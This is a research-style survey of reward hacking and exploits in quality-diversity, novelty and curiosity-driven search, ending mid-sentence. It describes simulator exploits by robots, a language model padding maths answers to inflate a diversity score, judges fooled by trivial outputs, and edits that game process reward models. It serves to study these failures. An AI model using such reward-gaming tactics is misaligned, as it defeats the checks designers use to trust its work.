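MAP-Elites will fill an empty cell in its behaviour grid with anything that lands there, however strange or slow, even if the designer expected the cell to stay empty. The best-known example comes from an experiment in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), in which an archive of gaits helped a six-legged robot keep walking after damage.

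### The six-legged robot and its archive

The robot has 18 motors, three in each leg. Six numbers per leg define a gait by controlling how far the joints swing, when they move and how long they stay raised. Each of the 36 numbers has 21 possible values, which gives about 4 × 10^47 gaits. Fitness was the distance the robot moved forward in five simulated seconds.

The behaviour descriptor recorded the share of time each foot touched the ground. With five levels per foot (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), the grid had 5^6 = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of them using 40 million evaluations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer. In a separate comparison with 20 million evaluations each, random sampling filled about 8,600 cells. Its fastest gait reached 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.40 for MAP-Elites.

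When damage slows the physical robot, it uses the archive as follows:

1. Try the gait with the highest predicted speed. The first predictions come from the simulator, and later choices include a small bonus for uncertainty.
2. Measure the real speed with a camera on the robot.
3. Correct the predictions for that gait and for gaits with similar foot contact.
4. Repeat until a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

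Suppose a gait has a predicted speed of 0.40 metres per second but reaches only 0.10, a shortfall of 0.30. With the settings that Cully and colleagues used, the program then lowers its prediction by about 0.23 for a gait that differs by 25 percentage points in one foot's contact time, but by only about 0.02 for a gait that differs by 100 points in one foot. One failed trial therefore rules out a whole family of similar gaits but barely changes the predictions for very different ones.

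Cully and colleagues damaged the robot in four ways, including cutting the power to one leg and removing two legs. A standard hand-designed gait slowed to 0.05 metres per second or less. The robot found replacement gaits with median speeds between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, typically after eight trials and about a minute.

### Walking on elbows

One cell of the grid was for gaits in which none of the robot's six feet touched the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought this was impossible, but MAP-Elites filled the cell. The video showed the simulated robot flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows with its feet in the air.

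The robot had to flip onto its back first, but the flip didn't count because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial to measure the settled gait and not the starting position. This rule may not have mattered, because 0.3 seconds of contact is only 6% of a five-second trial. If the program rounded to the nearest level, it would have put the robot in the same cell anyway.

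An unscored start can hide a flip, but it can also prevent exploits. When Karl Sims first bred creatures to move over land, he scored them on average speed, and they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. He removed the reward for falling by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

The elbow gait passes the working test of whether the designers would accept it, so it isn't an exploit. Cully, Clune and Mouret co-wrote the collection that lists it as valid. The gait moved the robot forward without using its feet, as the cell required, and could be valuable if the feet were broken. But a designer who wanted the robot to carry a load on its back would reject it.

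The elbow gait is a legitimate entry in a catalogue of ways to move, but this robot probably couldn't have relied on it to recover from damage. Cully and colleagues report that when the robot flipped over, the program that estimated distance from the camera could be wrong by several metres in either direction, so they set any distance below zero or above two metres to zero. An elbow gait that performed well could therefore be scored zero, and the robot would then try another gait.

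The correction could introduce another loophole. If an overturned robot stayed in place but the program reported 1.9 metres, the robot would record a speed of 0.38 metres per second and might select that gait. Testing on a physical robot removes the simulator's errors, but it still requires an automatic score, which can also be wrong.

### The disabled gripper

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar surprise with a robot arm. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect controllers that would move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. With a working gripper, the arm learned to grasp the box and even launch it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily.

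MAP-Elites found a way to use the box to open the gripper. The arm pushed the box towards its own base, moved the closed gripper even closer to the base, and swept it quickly across the table. The impact with the box forced the fingers apart, and they closed firmly around it. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

This behavior is an exploit if the purpose was to study what an arm can do without grasping, but an excellent solution if the purpose was to recover from a broken gripper, provided that a real gripper would give way without breaking. Lehman and colleagues list it under unintended debugging, with other cases where evolution exposed bugs in software or hardware.

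The search for variety probably helped, because each new position of the box could fill an empty cell, and a single accidental grasp would open up many cells that pushing couldn't reach. But evolution can also work around a disabled part without a behaviour grid. In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved neural networks to move a simulated arm to a target. A bug had disabled the main motor, so the arm couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round. The researchers noticed the bug because evolution was taking five times as long as before.

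### A case where MAP-Elites did better

In *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on Locomotion Tasks*, Brych and Cully (2020) compared MAP-Elites with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that repeatedly adjusts a single neural network and limits the size of each change. Both methods trained networks to move a simulated six-legged robot as far as possible in five seconds. A strange gait appeared mainly with PPO, which, unlike MAP-Elites, doesn't seek variety.

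The network received only the time within a repeating one-second cycle in the open-loop version, and the current positions of the 18 joints in the closed-loop version. Brych and Cully tried hundreds of settings in the open-loop version and 50 per method in the closed-loop version, then ran the best settings 20 times. For MAP-Elites, they measured the best solution in the archive.

| Version | Simulation steps per run | MAP-Elites, median distance | PPO, median distance |
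|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 255 million | 3.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Closed-loop | 1.6 billion | 6.9 m | 6.6 m |

In the open-loop version, PPO often produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked upside down. Brych and Cully call this an easily found local optimum and attribute it to the shape of the robot model, in which the lower part of each leg extends above the knee. When the robot is on its back, these ends presumably reach the ground and act as feet. MAP-Elites found faster gaits, including one they named "aspiring bipedal". In the closed-loop version, PPO also learned fast gaits, such as a gallop.

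This is evidence that searching for variety does not always produce more exploits. But upside-down walking scored poorly, like the lunges of Lehman and Stanley's two-legged robots, so a better search could find a higher-scoring gait using the fitness function alone. Even the best individual in the first generation of MAP-Elites travelled more than 1.5 metres.

The comparison also doesn't show which method found more loopholes. MAP-Elites again used foot contact as its descriptor, so its archives may well have contained upside-down robots in the cells for little or no contact. Brych and Cully compared only the fastest solutions and don't report how many PPO runs ended upside down. PPO also differs from MAP-Elites in many ways besides lacking an archive, so these results can't isolate the effect of diversity.

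The winning gaits might be simulator exploits too. A robot that covers 6.9 metres in five seconds moves at about 1.4 metres per second. Brych and Cully modelled their robot on Cully and colleagues' robot, which reached a median of 0.32 metres per second when undamaged. The controllers were very different, so some of the increase may be real, but Brych and Cully left tests on a physical robot for future work.

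### Guarding against flips

A designer who wants the robot to stay upright can put this in the score. Samuelsen and Glette (2018), in *Multi-objective Analysis of MAP-Elites Performance*, evolved gaits for four simulated robots with four or six legs. Their grid recorded forward speed and turning rate, so gaits with similar speeds and turning rates competed on steadiness. Each gait received a penalty of

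10 × sideways error + average pitch + 10^(−h/0.05)

where pitch is how far the body tilts up or down and h is the average height of the body. The score was −5 times the base-10 logarithm of the penalty, with a minimum of zero. If h is in metres and the first two terms add up to 0.1, a robot that holds its body 10 cm above the ground scores 4.8, while one that drags it along at 2 cm scores 1.5.

This penalises most robots that fall over, but a robot that rolls sideways onto its back may have almost no pitch. If its elbows hold its body high enough, it could still score well. Samuelsen and Glette also left the first second of each gait unscored, which is long enough for a flip.

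Samuelsen and Glette didn't restart the simulator between gaits. If one gait flipped the robot, the next would start upside down and could enter the archive based on how it moved that way. One gait could therefore change the test for others, as GenProg's file deletion did. They limited the problem by ending a run if the robot stayed tilted or flipped for 20 evaluations in a row.

### The reality gap

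The reality gap is the difference between how a controller performs in a simulator and how it performs on a physical robot. It matters most when a gait depends on something the simulator gets wrong. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots, evolved by Cheney and colleagues, that exploited their simulator. To save computing time, the simulator took larger time steps when a robot had fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which let the lowest ones sink into the floor between steps. The simulator then pushed these cells back out, making the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

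A physical robot would get no such push. But a real six-legged robot might be able to walk on its elbows when overturned if its legs have the same shape as in the model. Repeating the simulated test can expose elites kept because of lucky evaluations, but not the vibrating robots, because the simulator makes the same error each time.

The experiment by Cully and colleagues gives a rough idea of the gap between simulated and real speeds. The best simulated gait reached 0.40 metres per second, while the undamaged physical robot reached a median of 0.32, or 20% less. These figures don't compare the same gait in both settings, and the robot stopped searching once a gait was good enough, so it may have missed a faster one.

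The undamaged robot needed a median of three trials and rarely stopped after the first, as it would have if the gait ranked best in simulation had performed as predicted. The first gait therefore almost always fell more than 10% short of the best remaining prediction. This was a modest failure, since the robot still ended up about 30% faster than with the hand-designed gait.

A gait that works in physical tests can still fail when conditions change. According to the team's press material for *Robots that can adapt like animals*, the researchers had tested a gait many times for a demonstration to visiting scientists. The university waxed the floor the day before, and the gait failed completely. The robot searched its archive again and was walking within a few minutes.

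This is a strong argument for archives when the robot can test its gaits. The robot would first try a simulator exploit with a hugely inflated speed, but the failed trial would take about eight seconds and lower the predictions for similar gaits. If exploits were scattered across the grid, the robot would have to rule out each group separately and could run out of trials, since Cully and colleagues stopped the search after 20. A designer who installs the fastest simulated gait without testing it has no such protection against exploits.

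### Selecting for gaits that transfer

Another approach is to account for the reality gap during evolution. In *The Transferability Approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) suggest that efficiency in simulation conflicts with transfer to the real robot, because the most efficient simulated solutions often exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly. If they are right, stronger selection on simulated speed can widen the gap.

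*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a method that treats transferability as a second objective. The method tests a few controllers on the physical robot and measures how far each one's behaviour differs from the simulation. It then estimates this difference for untested controllers, using a function that takes a solution's descriptors and returns a transferability score. The search can therefore evaluate most candidates in simulation while allowing for the simulator's limits.

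Suppose gait A moves at 0.40 metres per second in simulation and is estimated to lose 0.25 metres per second on the real robot. Gait B has a simulated speed of 0.30 and an estimated loss of 0.02, and gait C has a speed of 0.28 and a loss of 0.05. B is better than C on both objectives, so the search can discard C but keeps both A and B. A designer who wants a fast physical robot should choose B, because its expected speed on the real robot is 0.28, compared with 0.15 for A.

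In an earlier version of this work, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) evolved gaits for a real four-legged robot with eight joints and found efficient controllers that transferred well. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) combines the same approach with novelty search and local competition to build an archive of walking gaits.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the physical tests behind it. If the search finds a new kind of exploit that resembles a well-tested gait in the features used for the estimate, the program will wrongly rate it as likely to transfer. The approach also doesn't prevent exploits that work in reality. Krcah's somersaulter, for example, would probably transfer quite well, because a heavy head on a long pole also topples in the real world.

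### What share of elites fail?

In the recovery trials by Cully and colleagues, the robot tested only a few gaits, which its algorithm selected mostly for their high predicted speeds. The results therefore don't show how often gaits across the whole archive fail.

In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) tested whole archives in simulation. They evolved gaits for an intact six-legged robot with the same foot-contact descriptor and 15,625 cells, then removed one leg at a time and tested up to 10,000 gaits from each archive. A median of 21.3% of the gaits reached at least 0.2 metres per second.

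Many of the other 78.7% of gaits may have missed the threshold because they were too slow from the start, not because of the damage. The average speed in the archives of Cully and colleagues was only about 0.22 metres per second before any damage. Removing a leg in the simulator tests whether a gait can cope with damage, not whether it depends on a simulator error.

A second simulator would be a better check for such errors. Vassiliades and colleagues used different physics software from Cully and colleagues, and their best gaits for the intact robot had a median speed of 0.47 metres per second, compared with 0.40 for Cully and colleagues. The two searches also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the software alone. Running the same archive in both simulators would show how much their results differ, and a gait that is fast in only one of them would be a good candidate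 for a physical test.

Testing all 13,000 gaits on the physical robot, at eight seconds each, would take about 29 hours and cause a lot of wear. A designer could instead test a random sample of 100 gaits in about 13 minutes, counting a gait as a failure if it loses more than half of its simulated speed. If 30 failed, the failure rate for the whole archive would probably be between 21% and 39%. The designer should also test the fastest gaits separately, since simulator exploits are likely to be more common among them than in the whole archive.

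## When novelty or curiosity becomes the target

MAP-Elites kept the elbow-walking robot because the robot's behaviour descriptor put it in an empty cell, and the designers were happy with that result. But a measure of difference, like a fitness function, is only an automatic proxy for what the designer wants. Two robots can differ in many ways, and a designer usually cares about very few of them.

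Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. For measures of difference, this can happen in at least three ways:

- the search produces endless variety that has no value;
- the search collects novelty from random noise;
- candidates influence whatever measures the difference, without differing in any way that matters.

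### The maze without outer walls

Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their hard maze so that robots could leave and travel across the empty space outside. The table compares the results with those from the enclosed version.

| Maze | Solved by novelty search | Solved by fitness-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed | 39 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 runs | 2 of 100 runs |

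Novelty search rewarded robots for finishing in new places, and most of the new places were now outside the maze. Suppose we divide a maze of 200 by 200 units into squares of 5 by 5 units. A run of 250,000 evaluations could put an average of about 156 robots in each of the 1,600 squares. Once the easy squares are full, a robot can be novel only by getting further along the corridors, which is what the designer wants. If robots can also travel up to 1,000 units into a half-circle outside, they can reach more than 60,000 additional squares. The same run could then put an average of only about four robots in each square, so the easy places never fill up.

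New places outside the maze are also easy to reach. If a robot leaves the maze and drives 1,000 units in a straight line, a mutation that turns its offspring's path by one degree will make the offspring finish about 17 units from where its parent did. To reach a new place deep in the maze, a robot needs a network that can steer it around several corners.

The size of the space alone doesn't explain the failure. In another experiment in the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial, so the descriptor had 400 numbers and allowed a vast number of possible paths. Novelty search still solved the maze and wasn't significantly slower. They suggest this happened because NEAT starts with small networks, and chaotic paths generally require larger ones. Worthless variety therefore seems to do most harm when simple candidates can produce it. Gomes and colleagues'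 charging robots had a similar problem with the longer descriptor.

Fitness-based search did no better without the walls, so this experiment isn't an argument for going back to the objective.

### Minimal criteria and their cost

In 2010 Lehman and Stanley proposed minimal criteria novelty search, in which the designer sets a pass-or-fail test. Candidates that fail get a novelty score of zero and can breed only if no candidate passes. In the open maze, the test could be whether the robot finishes inside the original boundary. For the charging robots, it could be whether at least two of them survive.

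A pass-or-fail test puts less pressure on candidates than a fitness score does, because they gain nothing by exceeding the passing threshold. But it has three drawbacks.

Selection is effectively random until a candidate passes, which can take a long time if passing candidates are rare. A designer can avoid this wait by starting from a candidate that already passes, if one is available.

A strict test can also bring deception back. If robots have to finish within 100 units of the exit, one stuck in a nearby dead end passes, but the search may discard one that has turned back towards the real route.

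Finally, the test may have loopholes of its own. GenProg's empty list would meet even a sensible-sounding minimum for a program repair, such as passing at least one test, and novelty search would then explore different ways of returning an empty list.

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, evolved mazes together with the agents that solve them. Each agent has to solve at least one maze, and each maze has to be solved by at least one agent. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful paths through them. The method needs no novelty score, but the criterion by itself doesn't favour difficult mazes over trivial ones.

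### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Curiosity is the closest relative of novelty search in reinforcement learning. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next from its current observation and action. The agent's reward is the model's prediction error. As the model learns, familiar places yield less reward, so the agent has an incentive to move on.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. One version of the agent scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the patterns of remaining bricks became harder to predict as the agent scored, so scoring also increased the curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers create this overlap by placing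 new things to see along the path players should take.

Two curious agents playing Pong against each other also exposed an emulator fault that nobody was looking for. Their rallies became so long that the emulator broke and began to cycle randomly through background colours.

Random events can keep surprising an agent after it has nothing left to learn from them. Suppose an agent is rewarded for its prediction error, and a television shows a pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which always gives a squared error of 0.25. In a new room, the error is 1 on the first visit and halves with each later visit, so it is 0.125 on the fourth. From then on, the agent earns more reward by watching television than by returning to the room.

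If the reward is instead the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what happened, an agent with a perfect model still earns an average reward equal to the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. With two equally likely channels, the average is ln 2, or 0.69, and with a hundred it is ln 100, or 4.6. The agent will therefore seek out the most random events it can find or cause.

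To test this, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Without the television, agents trained only on this reward never found the goal, while those that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Adding the television drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, although some still learned to reach the goal eventually.

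This result became known as the noisy TV problem. Curiosity still made the agent very good at finding things it couldn't predict, but unpredictability no longer indicated progress through the maze.

Novelty search has the same weakness when trials involve chance. A robot that overreacts to sensor noise might finish in a different place every time, so identical copies of it would look novel. Averaging the final position over several trials would help, but it would require more evaluations.

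### Rewarding learning instead of surprise

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes a remedy in which an observation counts as novel only if it takes many steps to reach from those already in memory. Every television channel is one action away from the last, so changing channels earns no novelty reward. But this wouldn't help in the open maze, because distant places outside do take many steps to reach.

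Other methods try to separate uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that would remain. One method trains several models and rewards disagreement between them. The models disagree about an unexplored room, but with enough data they should all make the same average prediction for a noisy screen. Another method estimates the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) describe the problem as still open, arguing that such methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of data, and that noise dominates exploration while the data is being collected.

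Their own solution rewards learning progress, meaning the improvement in the model's predictions. It works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program records how wrong the model's prediction was.
2. The program periodically retrains the model on stored observations.
3. A second network learns to estimate how large the error would have been before the latest retraining.
4. The reward is the logarithm of that estimated old error minus the logarithm of the new error.

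If retraining halves the error in a room, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. Retraining doesn't change the error on the random screen, so the reward there averages zero. Hou and colleagues compared this method with six others on noisy images of digits, a 3D maze and Atari games. They report that its reward settled faster and that it explored more of the maze and scored higher in the Atari games.

They also proved, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing, and otherwise at least proportional to the information gained. An upper limit on the reward would be more useful for preventing gaming, since this proof sets only a lower limit and doesn't rule out high rewards for learning very little.

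The logarithm creates one such possibility. Reducing an error from 0.002 to 0.001 earns the same reward as reducing one from 1 to 0.5, so an agent could be rewarded well for perfecting predictions that are already good enough. Forgetting creates another, because if the error in one room rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while the agent trains elsewhere, the agent can return and earn a reward of ln 4, or 1.39, by learning the same thing again. Retraining on stored observations should limit this. An agent rewarded for learning progress can also earn as much from learnable trivia as from useful knowledge.

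By 2026, researchers broadly agreed on rewarding improvement, but not on how to measure it. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) lists rewarding a system for its own improvement as one of the defining features of curiosity in this tradition. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a model can keep learning while its error stays level or rises for a time, which would make a reward based on the change in error zero or negative. It proposes measuring changes in the model's parameters instead, and acknowledges that this is also a proxy for learning progress.

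### Looking diverse by adding text

Unlike a noisy television, which is part of the environment, the text a program uses to measure a language model's diversity comes from the model itself, so the model can change the measurement directly.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, wanted to counter the tendency of reinforcement learning to make a model's answers more alike. Their method samples several answers to each question. A separate embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The diversity score is based on the volume that these vectors span. For two answers with similarity c, the squared volume is

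1 − c²

Identical answers have a similarity of 1 and score zero, while unrelated answers have a similarity of 0 and score 1.

They chose volume because average distance can easily be high when answers have very little variety. Suppose distance is 1 minus the similarity, and a model gives two identical answers and two that are their exact opposites. These four answers have an average distance of 1.33 and a volume of 0, while four unrelated answers have an average distance of 1 and a volume of 1. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled each model 100 times.

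| Training | Different cities | Most common recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2 | Tokyo (97), New York (3) |
| Quality and average distance | 4 | New Orleans (48), Asheville (37) |
| Quality and volume | 11 | Budapest (45), Chiang Mai (22) |

The volume score also had a loophole. On school maths problems, the quality reward checked only the final answer, so the model learned to answer correctly and then add unrelated text. In one example, it worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then started on a multiple-choice question about sums of powers of five. If such additions cut the similarity between two answers from 0.9 to 0.3, their squared volume would rise from 0.19 to 0.91, even if the solutions were the same.

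Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the question and the answer, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model got round this too, by adding text that was similar enough to the question to pass but did nothing to solve it. After correctly totalling the hours that a man called Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, it invented a second problem about walking his dog.

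Replacing the answer check with a reward model, a network trained to judge the quality of a whole response, eliminated the exploit because the additions then lowered the quality score. With this reward, the method raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%, while accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed.

A reward model is still an automatic judge, and Lyu and colleagues found judges that accepted a single opening brace as a correct answer. A more direct fix might be to cut everything after the final answer before measuring diversity, but the model could then move its irrelevant text to the beginning.

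Even without such an exploit, too much weight on diversity can lower quality. When Chen and colleagues gave the diversity term more weight on general instructions, the share of unique four-word sequences rose from 69% to 96%, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

Dharna and colleagues mention a related case in quality-diversity search, from work by Pourcel and colleagues on generating programming puzzles. A language model generated the puzzles, and a language model also labelled them by kind. The generated puzzles exploited the labelling system. This is a serious weakness for an archive. If a puzzle only has to mention graphs to be labelled "graph algorithms", it can fill an empty cell without requiring any graph algorithm. The archive would then appear to cover skills that its puzzles don't test.

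### A searched reward and an unseen reset

If hand-written rewards for exploration have loopholes, evolution might find a better reward. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, using agents that had to find keys and open doors in simple grid worlds.

Each candidate reward had four "needs", for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or box. Every need started an episode at 0.5. The matching event reduced it, and in some candidates it grew back over time. The agent's extra reward at each step was the fall in

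w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

where h is the level of a need and w is its weight. An evolution strategy called CMA-ES adjusted the weights and rates, scoring each candidate by how well agents learned two tasks with it. The reward it selected also helped on a third task that it hadn't seen. Average success during training was 0.457, compared with 0.064 for an ordinary novelty reward and 0.004 for the task reward alone.

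Metoyer then retrained agents on one of the original tasks with an additional action, which set all four needs to zero without a penalty. The selected weights were 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, so using this action at the first step earns 0.25 × 2.558, or about 0.64, the most extra reward an agent can get in a whole episode. Metoyer had registered a prediction of collapse before running the test.

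| Reward | Reset action | Average success during training | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by evolution | No | 0.829 | 20 of 20 |
| Selected by evolution | Yes | 0.136 | 4 of 20 |
| Task reward only | No | 0.286 | 8 of 20 |

The reset raised the extra reward per episode by only about 8%, from 0.592 to 0.637, but it cut average success by 84%. Late in training, the agents used it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among the seven actions. A single press may be enough to cause the drop in success, because three of the four needs never grow back. After a reset, picking up the key and opening the door no longer earn anything extra.

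The evolutionary search could not select against this weakness because no candidate had been tested with a reset action. Metoyer recommends including anticipated exploits in the environments used for selection, though this only helps with exploits that someone has thought of. The experiment covered one reward, one task and a reset that carried no penalty, but it shows that a reward's success on new tasks can reveal little about its loopholes.

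### Asking a model what is interesting

People can often recognise an interesting difference without being able to define it. Woolley and Stanley gave this as a reason for letting a user choose among the robots that novelty search produced. Their method was eight to ten times faster than novelty search alone, even counting the user's time. But people tire, and a typical session of this kind lasts only 10 to 20 generations.

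OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to judge which new tasks would be interesting for an agent to learn, given those it can already do. It combines these judgments with a measure of learning progress, which excludes tasks that are pure noise. The language model can reject tasks that are learnable but pointless, such as collecting six stones after learning to collect five. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses language models to write new tasks as code, including the simulated world and the test for success.

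One objection is that this only replaces one proxy with another. The designer wanted interesting differences, first used distance to measure them, and now uses a language model to judge them. The model is trained on text people have written, so its judgements may favour what sounds interesting over what is, and may undervalue strange intermediate steps like those that led to the Picbreeder skull.

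The objection is correct, but some proxies are easier for a search to exploit than others. In OMNI, the agent practises the tasks that the model picks and cannot influence the model's judgement. The maths model trained by Chen and colleagues received a reward for every change that raised its diversity score, so it could find a loophole and its training pushed it to do so. Systems that generate tasks fall somewhere in between, because the generator writes the description that the judge reads.

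Errors can add up even when nothing is trained against the judge. Suppose 10% of proposed tasks are worthwhile and the judge accepts all of them, along with 5% of the worthless ones. Worthless tasks then make up 4.5 of every 14.5 accepted, or 31%. If the generator uses accepted tasks as examples, it will produce more like them, including worthless ones that the judge will probably accept for the same reason. Using one model for both jobs makes this worse, since the judge is likely to share the generator's blind spots.

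Showing the judge what an agent does, instead of a description of the task, would remove the easiest way to influence the judge. An agent could still influence it through behavior, as the robot claw did by hovering between the object and the camera.

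## Experiments that compare diversity-driven with objective-driven search for exploits

Few researchers have run both kinds of search on the same task and looked for exploits. Mouret and Clune did not count the loopholes each method found in their soft-robot runs, and neither did Brych and Cully in their comparison with PPO.

A fair comparison gives both searches the same evaluation budget and splits the objective-driven search into separate runs. A single objective-driven run returns only one solution, so a count of distinct exploits would favor an archive of a hundred solutions. For example, an experiment might compare 100,000 evaluations of MAP-Elites with the pooled winners of ten objective-driven runs of 10,000 evaluations each.

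To recognise exploits, the comparison also needs a check that doesn't depend on the fitness function, such as a person watching the solutions, an answer key or a list of known loopholes.

Finally, the comparison needs a rule for when two exploits are the same. The behaviour descriptor is a poor basis for this rule because the diversity-driven search selects for spread in those very features, so it would have the higher count even if every cell held the same exploit. A stricter rule treats two exploits as different only if a fix for one leaves the other working. Krcah's somersaulters with poles of 80 cm and 120 cm would then count as one exploit.

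The number of kinds of exploit found grows with search effort. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes how Böhme and colleagues treat fuzzing, which tests a program with large numbers of generated inputs, as a problem of discovering species. A standard estimate from ecology can indicate how much is left to find. If 50 exploits belong to eight kinds, and three of those kinds turned up only once, the chance that the next exploit is of a new kind is about 3/50, or 6%.

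### Ways to beat the goalie in NHL 26

The clearest contrast comes from the games company Electronic Arts, whose playtesters look for ways of scoring that work too reliably against the computer-controlled goalie in the ice hockey game NHL 26. They have to start again whenever the goalie changes. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning to do this job. Each agent controlled one attacker against the goalie, used the same buttons and sticks as a human player, and could act only on every fifth frame. It earned a reward for each goal, plus smaller ones for moving the puck towards the net and taking promising shots.

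Fuchs and colleagues first trained 20 agents independently, with different random seeds. Nine learned to score with a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven with a backhand from the right. Splitting the budget into 20 runs therefore added only one pattern to the one a single run would have found. A third pattern could still exist, because 20 runs have about a 5% chance of missing a pattern that appears in 14% of runs.

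They then trained agents one after another and barred each from repeating what the earlier ones had done:

1. Train an agent until it reaches a 90% scoring chance or stops improving for 50,000 steps.
2. Let it score 100 goals, and record its average shot position and most common type of shot.
3. Train a new agent from scratch, with no reward for scoring within two metres of a recorded position with the same type of shot.
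4. Repeat, skipping the record for any agent whose scoring chance stays below 10%.

The record works like a novelty archive with a cutoff at two metres. An agent gains nothing by shooting from further away than that, so beyond the cutoff it just tries to score as often as possible.

Fuchs and colleagues ran two series of this kind, and ten agents in each were enough to find the two original patterns and eight more. The second series took 14 hours. The 20 independent runs took between 16 and 152 minutes each, for a total of between 7.6 and 48.4 hours. The budgets weren't matched, but the independent runs had twice as many agents and at least half as much time, so budget alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

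When Fuchs and colleagues showed the results of their first run to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that playtesters had already found. These exploits still worked because the experiment used an outdated version of the game. Fuchs and colleagues don't name the six, to avoid helping players exploit the game, so the snapshot and the backhand may or may not be among them. The independent runs therefore found at most two of the known exploits.

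New strategies became harder to find as the record grew. In the longer series, all of the first ten agents passed the 10% threshold, but only six of the next nine and three of the last eleven did. The strategies also appeared in a different order in the two series, and each series produced at least one that the other didn't. An exploit may therefore still work even if it doesn't reappear when a designer changes the goalie and runs the search again. Running the old agent against the new goalie isn't conclusive either, because a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can make the agent fail without closing the loophole, so playtesters still have to try the exploit by hand.

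Some agents scored without shooting, which nobody had expected. The original record missed these goals because it stored a strategy only when the agent took a shot. Fuchs and colleagues fixed this by recording the puck's last position before the goal. A MAP-Elites grid can miss unexpected behaviours in the same way if one of its axes covers too small a range.

Averaging an agent's shooting positions caused a different problem. One agent shot from either of two places, depending on where it started, and about a third of its shots fell outside the two-metre circle around the average, so later agents could still earn rewards for those shots. If an agent used two spots six metres apart equally often, the average would be three metres from each, and the ban would cover neither.

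This is strong evidence that barring repeats can uncover more exploits than restarting the same search. However, it comes from reinforcement learning and covers only two series and one game. People also had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were legitimate ways to score. The total of ten depends on the two-metre rule, since a wider circle would have merged some of the strategies.

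Other work also supports closing an exploit and searching again. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that alternating between attacks and repairs made automatic graders harder to cheat than a single repair based on a fixed set of attacks did.

### Four searches with the same budget

Shihab and Afrin (2026) did match the budgets in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They searched for exploits of a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a worked solution to a maths problem. Each search edited correct solutions, and an edit counted as an exploit if it raised the solution's average score but made the final answer wrong according to an answer key.

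The behaviour grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes. The kinds included adding a confident but unjustified conclusion, repeating the wrong answer and inserting extra steps that appear to check it. Every search could try 45 edits per problem.

| Search | Cells with an exploit | Average of the best score gain on each problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single objective | 18% | 0.009 |
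| MAP-Elites | 40% | 0.021 |
| Random edits | 40% | 0.022 |
| Every cell in turn | 48% | 0.024 |

The objective-driven search found exploits in fewer cells, its exploits were weaker on average, and it didn't reach the highest score. But random edits did as well as MAP-Elites, so the advantage came from trying many kinds of edit and not from keeping an archive. With 45 tries and 25 cells, a search can try every cell, and Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show a need for MAP-Elites. An archive might matter more on a grid too large to enumerate.

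The cells also exaggerate the number of distinct loopholes. Most of the exploits relied on padding, which works because the model's step scores are averaged. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, adding m steps with an average score of u changes the overall average by

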